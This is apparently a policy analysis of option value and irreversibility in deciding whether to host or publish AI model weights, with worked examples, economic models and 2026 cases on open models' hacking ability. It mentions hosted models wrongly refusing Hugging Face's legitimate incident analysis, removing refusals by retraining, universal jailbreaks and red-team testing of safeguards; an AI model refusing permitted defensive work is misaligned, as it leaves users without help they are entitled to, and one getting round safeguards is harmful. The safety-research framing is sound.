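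Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to companies. In the version that Fisher describes, a firm can pay a fixed sum for a factory that will make one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall next period and then stay the same. The usual rule is to build if the expected return minus the cost is above zero. But a firm that can wait a period can choose not to build if the price falls. It should therefore build now only if that is worth more than waiting, and waiting is often worth much more than zero. Fisher shows that the environmental and business versions of option value are formally the same. The option to postpone a decision is valuable only if you will learn more, and learning more is valuable only if you can still change the decision.

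An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 paper to make the point that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. They also explain that option value corrects an analysis that leaves out later choices, and is not a separate benefit, like scenery, to add to an analysis that already includes them. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, claims that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. That would be true of a system that averaged over outcomes before allowing for its own later choices, but not of one that allowed for them first.

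### A two-period example

In an example with invented numbers, a model brings benefits of 10 per period if it is safe and does net damage of 30 per period if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is p. The example has two equally weighted periods, and the developer learns whether the model is dangerous at the end of the first.

In any period when people use the model without knowing whether it is safe, the expected result is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. A developer that hosts the model gets this in the first period. In the second, it keeps the model up if it is safe and withdraws it otherwise, which is worth 10 − 10p. An open-weight release is worth 10 − 40p in each period, because the developer can't withdraw it. A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period. If it still learns whether the model is safe, for instance through laboratory tests, it releases only a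 safe model in the second period and gets 10 − 10p.

| Choice in the first period | Expected worth | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model | 20 − 50p | 17.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Publish the weights | 20 − 80p | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 10 − 10p | 9.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 10 − 40p, or 0 if that is negative | 8 | 2 | 0 |

When p is 0.2, publishing now is worth 4, waiting and learning nothing is worth 2, and waiting and learning the truth is worth 8. Publishing now is therefore a mistake for a developer that would learn the truth by waiting. An analyst who used averages would still recommend publishing, because 4 is more than both zero and 2. The option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting, which is 6.

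Publishing beats zero as long as p is below 1/4, but it beats waiting only when p is below 1/7. Hosting beats waiting until p reaches 1/4, so publishing needs a stricter gate. The odds of danger are one to three at a probability of 1/4 and one to six at 1/7. Whatever odds the developer started with, the evidence for publishing therefore has to reduce them by twice the factor required for hosting.

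The factor is two only because there are two periods. If a dangerous model would keep doing the same damage for ten periods after publication, and the developer would still learn the truth after one, the evidence would have to be ten times stronger for publishing than for hosting. Doubling the damage would halve the acceptable odds for both hosting and publishing. A hosted model that could do enormous damage in its first period would therefore need very strong evidence, even if the developer could withdraw it completely afterwards.

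### When only use reveals the danger

Waiting is much less attractive if the developer can learn the truth only by letting people use the model, because it then learns nothing by waiting. A hosted trial is then worth running as long as p is below 0.4. At p = 0.3, the developer expects to lose 2 in the first period, while it finds out the truth, and to gain 7 in the second. Publishing the weights would reveal the same truth, but the developer couldn't then withdraw the model.

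Fisher and Hanemann use the term dependent learning for information that comes from the development itself. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. Independent learning comes from other sources, such as biological research into whether wild plants have medicinal uses. They thought independent learning was often more relevant to decisions about nature. They also stressed that dependent learning justifies only as much development as is needed to get the information, which might be just a couple of wells.

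AI developers learn from both laboratory tests and ordinary use. They can test in a laboratory whether a model writes working exploits, but GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear only in ordinary use. A hosted trial is like an exploratory well because a developer can start with a few customers and still stop.

The hosted trial is useful only if the developer can learn from it about the dangers of releasing the weights, though. Customers of a hosted model can't remove its refusals by retraining it, so a trial without incidents is little evidence of what people would do with the weights. The developer can remove the refusals itself and test the result, but it can't try everything that thousands of strangers would. Some dangers may therefore appear only after open release, which would make the hosted trial less useful. Publishing the weights of a smaller model first might reveal some of them at a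 lower risk.

### What openness would have to be worth

So far the example has treated hosted and open models as equally useful, which understates the value of open ones. Researchers can study published weights directly, and a hospital can run a published model without sending patients' records to another company. Suppose these advantages are worth an extra e per period when the model is safe.

The developer can publish at once, or it can run a hosted trial and publish in the second period if the model turns out to be safe. By publishing at once, it gains the extra benefit one period earlier, which is worth (1 − p)e. But if the model is dangerous, the damage continues in the second period, at an expected cost of 30p. Publishing at once is better only if:

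(1 − p)e > 30p

At p = 0.2, e has to exceed 7.5, or three quarters of what the hosted model achieves in a period. Few models are likely to gain that much from being open for one extra period. At p = 0.01, e has to exceed only about 0.3, and many models would gain that much.

Two people who agree completely about the benefits of openness can still disagree about a particular release if one thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous and the other thinks the chance is 1 percent. More argument about the value of open research won't settle that disagreement, but evidence about the model might, and the purpose of a gate is to get that evidence.

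Putting the loss at 30p also assumes that a dangerous model causes harm only if this developer publishes it. If another company publishes an equivalent model during the trial, withholding the weights prevents less harm.

### What has to go right with a hosted release

A hosted release is worth more than an open one in this example only because the developer withdraws a dangerous model and the harm then stops. Let c be the share of the second-period harm that it can expect to prevent in this way. Hosting is then worth:

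20 − 80p + 30pc

If c is 1, this comes to the original 20 − 50p. If c is 0, hosting is worth the same as publishing the weights, even though the developer could in theory switch the model off.

For c to be high, the developer has to discover the danger and be willing to withdraw the model, and withdrawal has to stop the harm. Suppose the developer has an 80 percent chance of discovering the danger and an 80 percent chance of acting on it, and that withdrawal stops 80 percent of the harm. Then c is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. At p = 0.2, hosting is then worth about 7.1, which is less than the 8 from waiting. This comparison is slightly biased toward waiting, because it assumes that a developer who waits is certain to learn the truth, and laboratory tests also miss things.

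Each of the three can fail in practice. Developers took days or months to notice the 2026 break-ins, customers can press a provider to bring a model back, and withdrawing a model can't erase a recipe for a pathogen that someone has already copied. For a harm like the last, c is close to zero, so a hosted release should have nearly as strict a gate as an open one.

### When learning is a reason for less caution

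Intuitively, someone who expects to learn more should keep more options open. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) compared two decision-makers who hold the same beliefs today, one of whom expects better information before the next decision. If today's choice is all or nothing and permanent, the one who expects better information would rather wait whenever the other would. Epstein also found that the prospect of better information makes a planner pave over less farmland for highways in the first period.

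The pattern does not hold in Epstein's analysis of savings. Spending money today is irreversible in the sense that it limits what a person can do later. Yet expecting to know more soon can lead a person to save either more or less, depending on their preferences. Epstein found a similar ambiguity in a model of a firm.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people have consumed in total. If scientists will soon know how toxic it is, people could reasonably go on consuming for now and cut back later if necessary. But because they will adjust their later consumption to what the scientists find, they may also end up exposed to more risk, which is a reason to start cutting back today. Which effect wins depends on people's attitudes to risk. The prospect of better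 science justifies more prevention now only if:

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. For one common family of preferences, in which people dislike losing a given percentage of their wealth equally whether rich or poor, the condition holds only when relative risk aversion is below one. Economists often assume a higher figure, in which case the prospect of better science justifies consuming more now. According to Gollier and colleagues, adding a constraint that makes past consumption irreversible leaves the comparison basically the same.

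*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, argues that the original intuition holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The intuition still fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption between periods.

These exceptions matter more for hosted models than for open ones. A developer can't usefully publish half of a model's weights, so an open-weight release is close to the all-or-nothing choice for which Epstein's result is firm. With a hosted model, the provider can allow more or less use, and some harms from that use could build up slowly, as they do with toxic exposure. If people gradually come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, for example, the provider can't determine from theory alone whether the prospect of better research next year is a reason to restrict access today.

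### Delay can be irreversible too

A developer that delays a useful medical model can still release it later, but the release won't help people who died in the meantime. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about this problem in his work on irreversibility and precaution. If both acting and waiting can do permanent damage, a developer can't choose between them by following the rule "avoid irreversible harm".

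Precautions can themselves be hard to undo. The OECD points out that some equipment has only one use, so money spent on it to comply with a policy can be as impossible to recover as the environment the policy protects. Gollier and colleagues mention a similar concern about climate policy: a country that invests heavily in cutting emissions can't quickly get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. In AI, companies that build their products around a closed model during a long trial may find it too expensive to switch when an open one arrives.

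The option-value argument can include the losses caused by delay. At p = 0.2, running a hosted trial before publishing prevents expected harm of 6. If the expected loss from delaying publication is greater than 6, including anything that can never be recovered, the developer should publish at once. A permanent loss counts in full, but its permanence doesn't automatically make it outweigh the losses on the other side.

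For most models, a hosted trial also makes the objection much weaker. The patient who needs medical advice can get it from a hosted model, so delaying publication withholds only the added benefits of openness. Those benefits can still be large for people whom closed models wrongly refuse, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. The objection is stronger against withholding a model altogether, because then nobody outside the company benefits.

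The option value argument also counts against delay with no purpose. If the developer will learn nothing by waiting, the option value is zero and the delay has only downsides. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out, roughly when, and what result would change the decision. A six-month pause to test a model with its refusals removed could meet that standard, but a pause until everyone feels more comfortable probably couldn't.

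### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the irreversibility argument to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to go back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Each year without a disaster makes society more optimistic, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

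Under these assumptions, the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50 percent chance that a sector can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come. The result reverses when the potential damage is smaller than what the technology produces.

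In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The ideal tax on a sector's use of it is proportional to the chance that the sector can't switch back, so a sector twice as likely to be unable to switch back as an otherwise similar one should pay twice as much. This is about as close as economic theory comes to a formal statement that harder-to-reverse steps deserve stricter treatment, though a tax isn't a safety gate.

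The same formula would put almost no tax on a sector that could always switch back. This result assumes that everyone sees the disaster as soon as it begins and that every sector able to switch back does so at once, so recovery takes no time. Real recovery takes longer, so the result gives a developer little reason to expect a light gate just because it can switch its model off.

Acemoglu and Lensman's idea of irreversibility also covers more than whether a model's weights can be recalled. They suggest schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Adopting a hosted model could be irreversible in this sense even if its provider could shut it off in an afternoon. They urge caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

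Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. If adoption is reversible, the planner should then adopt AI fully at once unless the probability of danger is too high. With the numbers from the two-period example, the limit is again 0.4.

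Gans gets a more mixed answer when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should hold back somewhat, since it would be stuck with any harm it discovered. A planner who expects more harm than good may want to adopt a little AI just to learn whether it is harmful. If laboratories can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI, which Gans calls lab learning, nobody needs to adopt early to get that information, and the optimistic planner should wait if adoption is irreversible.

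He doubts that laboratories can discover some of the most important harms. An experiment might show that a chatbot makes cheating on an exam easier, but not how students and teachers will adapt over several years. His argument seems right for education and jobs. It is less convincing for bioweapons, because a laboratory can test much of the information a model can provide, and learning from real use would mean waiting for an attack.

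Gans also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, when the planner can still stop it. In an article for Business & Finance, he recalls the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, a chlorofluorocarbon. Governments eventually banned both, but only after lead had poisoned people and chlorofluorocarbons had damaged the ozone layer. People learned of the harm by using these products, but slowly, and banning chlorofluorocarbons didn't remove the gas already in the atmosphere.

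*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) considers the decision from the company's side. An AI firm privately knows the state of its technology and decides how often to publish information about performance and safety. It can improve the technology with a cheap, easily reversed patch, such as further fine-tuning, or an expensive, less reversible pivot, such as a new base model. The firm's best strategy is to wait until its technology reaches one of two trigger points, then make the corresponding change. Buhai argues that this explains why AI companies alternate between quiet spells, bursts of small updates and occasional big launches.

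In this model the firm maximises its own value and ignores harm to outsiders. Reversibility means how cheaply a new owner could undo a change if lenders took over the firm. Debt doesn't affect the timing of easily reversed patches, but it can distort the timing of pivots, and the size of the distortion depends on how expensive they are to undo. So under this model a company has a reason to treat the two kinds of change differently, but there is no reason to think it would be careful enough about public safety. A pivot also differs from an open-weight release, because after a pivot a provider can often return its customers to the old base model.

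Buhai predicts that a firm will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, because new results could shift public opinion at an awkward moment. The prediction comes from a theoretical model and still needs testing against real release notes. If it is correct, companies will tend to disclose least just before they make the changes that are hardest to reverse, so a gate would have to require the evidence rather than rely on what they choose to publish.

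## Does withholding weights buy time, and for whom?

The main objection to strict gates on open weights is that an attacker who can't download one model can often download another. The case for waiting before publishing weights depends on withholding them to keep a capability away from people who would misuse it. If a comparable model is already available, a strict gate may prevent very little harm while denying everyone the benefits of openness.

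### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) were the first to state the objection in full, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a method for assessing how much risk publishing a model's weights adds. An analyst first specifies the threat, such as a criminal who wants help writing malware, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst next looks for evidence that publishing the weights adds to the risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. By this test, the altered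 Llama model's answer about ricin added almost no risk.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. Without that evidence, a developer can publish its weights only if critics, rather than the developer, carry the burden of proof.

The comparison also works less well when many companies rely on it. Suppose five developers publish weights, each for a model slightly better at hacking than the one before. Each can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Since nobody can recall published weights, every release permanently makes the next one easier to justify.

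The added risk also depends on what kind of substitute exists. If the only comparable model is a hosted one, publishing equally capable weights gives attackers a version without the provider's controls, which adds some risk even if the two models score the same on every test. Tse and colleagues accept comparing a model with existing tools but warn that a comparison made on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, partly because people can train the model further. They recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

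### How far behind are open models?

A company that withholds the weights of the best model can delay others only until they catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

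*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks only at hacking. It puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

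Other estimates are longer. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, to be about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 about level with a six-month-old closed model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag on hacking at six to seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the lag is almost twice as long as the public ones suggest, although poor service from the companies hosting open models may exaggerate it in the private tests.

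Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the time between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one, but a particular user's wait may be shorter or longer. A spy agency might steal the closed model the week it comes out, while a small hospital might need another year after the open release to find someone who can set the model up.

### Who waits longest?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was free and easy to get, but won't go to much trouble for one. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

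The developer has four choices. It can keep the model under controlled access, either on its own servers or for approved users. It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. It can publish at once with safeguards, which skilled users can remove, or publish at once with hardly any restrictions. Commey compares the results for society as a whole:

welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harm) − one-time loss

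"Discounted" means later benefits and harms count for less. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm depends on the amount of opportunistic misuse and on how far adversaries' capabilities exceed defenders'. A large lead does disproportionately more damage. The one-time loss is the expected damage, beyond ordinary misuse, from being unable to recall the weights. In the baseline example, it is 0.38 for a safeguarded release, 0.52 for a minimally restricted one and zero for controlled access. Controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for instance if someone breaks into the provider, so Commey later varies its figure.

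While the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each look for an adequate substitute. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group is still without a substitute after t years is:

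e^(−λt)

After one year, the chance of still lacking the capability is 39 percent for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. Publishing the weights would have given both groups the model at the start, so it would have raised the adversaries' chance of having the capability after a year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If the model is equally useful to both, the defenders gain more from its release.

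Over the long run, a group under restriction gets this fraction of the discounted access it would have had after an immediate release:

λ / (λ + discount rate)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73 percent and defenders 67 percent. Each group's fraction always rises with λ, its rate of finding substitutes, so restriction gives the faster group an advantage in access. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

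Even when restriction favours adversaries, the developer shouldn't necessarily publish. Publication still gives adversaries the model sooner, and they may do more damage with it than defenders can prevent. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so release adds slightly more to their capability than to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because they hardly look for substitutes and would otherwise go without. The developer can't undo the release if any of these estimates is wrong.

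Withholding a model doesn't delay an adversary that already has an adequate substitute, but it may leave defenders without a useful tool. In that case, restriction is worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. This is a serious simplification, because one of the main substitutes is the next open model, which everyone gets on the same day. If both groups waited for that model, restriction would delay them about equally. Adversaries gain an advantage mainly through theft, fraudulent accounts and other routes that law-abiding defenders won't use.

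### What the simulation can and can't tell a developer

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss. The table gives each policy's welfare in the baseline example (less negative is better) and the share of combinations in which that policy was best.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline example | Best policy in |
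|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first period, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares in the last column come from inputs that Commey chose as illustrations, not estimates from data, so they are not probabilities and do not imply an 80 percent chance that a developer should publish sooner or later. They also change a lot with the range of values allowed. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3 percent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

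The direction in which the results move is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution to 12.9 percent in the fastest. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore worry at least as much about casual attackers as about spies. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as the value of broad participation in defence went from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest.

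Doubling the one-time loss from its baseline of 0.38 would by itself be enough to make an immediate safeguarded release worse than controlled access, but the simulation only covers values up to 0.65. Someone who thinks a published model might help cause a pandemic would choose a much higher value, and Commey leaves the user to supply the loss from such catastrophes.

The calculation also leaves out part of the value of waiting. Commey assumes that the developer commits to a release date in advance, so a developer that learns something alarming during a defender-first period publishes anyway. If the developer could cancel the release, the period would also have option value.

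### A head start for defenders

Early access helps defenders only if they put protection in place before adversaries get a comparable model and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey's formula for the chance of this is:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries, given unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

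Suppose defenders take two years on average, so μ is 0.5, and adversaries take three months, so λ is 4. A head start of one year then succeeds with a probability of only about 0.11. Extending it forever would barely raise the probability, to one in nine, because the adversaries usually finish first anyway. Defenders would have to work faster to improve the odds much.

Z.ai tried a much shorter head start in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and claimed that its models had already found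 more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Under Commey's baseline rates, defenders need about five months on average, and a two-week head start has a 9 percent chance of success. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, the chance would be 62 percent. Two weeks is probably long enough to find many flaws, but the backlog of Linux kernel crashes suggests it is not long enough to fix them all.

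Publishing a fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start that ends when the fixes are written may therefore leave users exposed until they receive them.

Commey recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected. This is a better rule than a fixed date, but the developer would need reports from those it gave early access. They may also protect only their own systems, in which case giving ten large security companies early access does little for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone.

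### Could the delay have changed the decision?

Developers have left very different amounts of time between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

| Model | Announcement | Weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019, for the largest version | 264 days |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 16, 2026, with hosted access | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |

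OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, so it had almost nine months to see what people did with those before deciding whether to release the largest, and it could have stopped at any stage. But GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards, and a company whose competitors are a few months behind would find it much harder to wait that long.

The gpt-oss models show why the interval between announcement and release is a poor measure of caution on its own. OpenAI published the models the day it announced them, so outsiders had no time to test them first. But Commey notes that before publication, OpenAI had tested how the model behaved after being trained to misbehave. That test could have stopped the release, and it addressed what people can do with the weights.

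Kimi K3 is the most revealing case because outsiders published a safety assessment during the interval. Moonshot had already said that it would release the weights by July 27 when the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if it was told to and given initial access, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. However, Kimi K3 didn't manage a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models managed 20.

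Moonshot published the weights on schedule. A careful reviewer might also have approved the release, since the worst result was still well short of the best closed models. But if Moonshot had decided what result would make it cancel, it would have had very little time to act on it. The testers had only days, and customers were already expecting the weights. The eleven days gave the public time to learn about the danger, but were probably too short to prevent it.

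Z.ai's two-week delay had a clearer purpose, because the company gave a safety reason for it. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. But Z.ai had said roughly when it would publish, and by mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking. The delay at least gave Z.ai time to improve the safeguards, although users can remove them.

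Mistral, a French AI company, opened a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026. A preview like that can serve as a trial for an open release if the company decides beforehand what result would make it keep the weights private, but otherwise it is closer to a staged marketing launch.

### The argument for open weights in 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Intel, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Astral Codex Ten summarizes their side's position as a belief that bad people will get open models whatever the law says, and that good people can use them to defend themselves. Several signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run the models.

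Hugging Face had just provided the best example for the second half of that argument. Hosted models refused to help it analyse the July break-in because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to review more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, reconstruct the attack and identify the affected credentials. Running the model locally also kept sensitive evidence from reaching an outside provider. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 less than four weeks before the break-in, so even a two-month delay in its release would have left Hugging Face with an older or different model.

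The case shows that restrictions can hinder a defender during an emergency, but not that only a public release could have helped. Commey suggests letting critical organisations run a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines, or having hosted providers lift their filters for identified responders in an emergency. Either could work for a national power company, but neither seems likely to reach every small firm that gets hacked, and Hugging Face itself might not have qualified. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models refuse.

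Anthropic was the most conspicuous absence from the letter. It said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". That commitment is narrower than it sounds because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

OpenAI signed the letter but had become more worried by August. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the GLM-5.3 announcement by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, argues in reply that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete a full exploit in July. That was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, compared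 with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 78.0 percent for Claude Mythos 5. The Firefox attacks in October make the article's view harder to defend.

AISI replies to supporters of openness that defenders need time, and that they can use it only if they have access to the best closed models before everyone has something similar. It says that publishing a model that is highly capable at hacking creates a persistent and irreversible risk. It also acknowledges that open weights have real benefits, including safety research that requires them, and recommends better safeguards and audits rather than a ban.

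Astral Codex Ten makes a different case against acting now. It predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking, and that governments will ban such models once the damage becomes serious. It argues that campaigning for early restrictions would use up political goodwill and probably fail, while waiting would give supporters of openness a chance to prove themselves right. It applies the same argument to biological weapons, reasoning that AI would make attacks slightly deadlier before making them enormously deadlier, so the early attacks would warn governments. It concedes that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts one of these less deadly attacks first.

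This may be a sound prediction about politics, but it is a better argument for hacking than for biology. A ban after the first serious attack would apply only to later models. Defenders could still patch software against attacks using models already in circulation. But if one of those models could help somebody start a pandemic, the warning would have come too late to prevent its release.

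## How does the ability to roll back change what must be proved before deployment?

A developer that hosts its model can still act on a warning after launch, so it has two ways to argue that the launch is safe. It can claim that serious faults are unlikely (a prevention claim) or that it will catch and stop any faults before they cause unacceptable harm (a recovery claim). A developer that publishes the weights can make only the prevention claim. How much testing a recovery claim should replace depends on what harm the faults could cause and how quickly.

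### A safety case with both claims

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out both claims for a hypothetical hosted assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team, testers who play the attackers, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long they need to get around the safeguards, then estimates how many real novices would put in that much effort and how many would succeed. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the developer doesn't launch.

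The red team keeps working after launch, because far more people are then looking for ways around the safeguards and sharing what they find. If the estimated risk rises toward the threshold, the developer has one month to bring it down by fixing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, caused by a universal jailbreak (a method that makes the AI model answer any request). The simulated risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice may need months to do serious damage even with the AI model's full help. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary and the simulation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, and they leave harms that fast as an open question.

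The developer in this example still has to test the model thoroughly before launch, but a fast response saves it some work. It has to show that, even if the safeguards failed, the risk would stay below the threshold until it could respond. A developer that needs a week to respond has to defend a one-week forecast, while one that needed six months would fail in this simulation.

### What a small trial can prove

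A simple formula shows when the ability to withdraw a model should count for more:

expected harm = users × fault rate × harm per fault × recovery time + residual harm

The fault rate is in faults per user per day, and recovery time is in days. Residual harm comes at the end because withdrawing the model doesn't stop it.

Suppose a fault occurs once per 100,000 user-days, and the developer needs three days to detect it and decide what to do, plus one day to withdraw the model. The table compares a full launch with a trial.

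| | Full launch | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Expected faults per day | 100 | 1 |
| Expected faults before withdrawal | 400 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one fault in the first three days | Practically 100% | 95% |

The 95 percent is 1 − e^(−3), where 3 is the expected number of faults in three days.

If the fault is a wrong charge that the company can refund, the trial is worthwhile. The company refunds four customers, and the developer learns about the problem before it affects hundreds. Suppose a reviewer would tolerate ten such faults. Before a full launch, the developer would have to show that the fault occurs no more than once per 4 million user-days. Before the trial, it would be enough to show a rate of no more than once per 40,000, a limit 100 times less strict.

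The developer can then use the trial to justify a larger one. If it fixes the fault and then sees no other for 30 days, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is below about one per million user-days. It could then offer the model to a million people and expect at most four faults before a withdrawal.

Starting small also helps much more than withdrawing quickly. If the developer in the example could withdraw the model in an hour instead of a day, a full launch would still produce about 304 faults.

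This assumes that the developer notices every fault. If its monitors catch only one in five, the chance of detecting the problem in the first three days of the trial falls from 95 to 45 percent, and it takes 15 days to reach 95 percent again. A trial's measures also miss some faults entirely, as they missed sycophancy when OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a few users.

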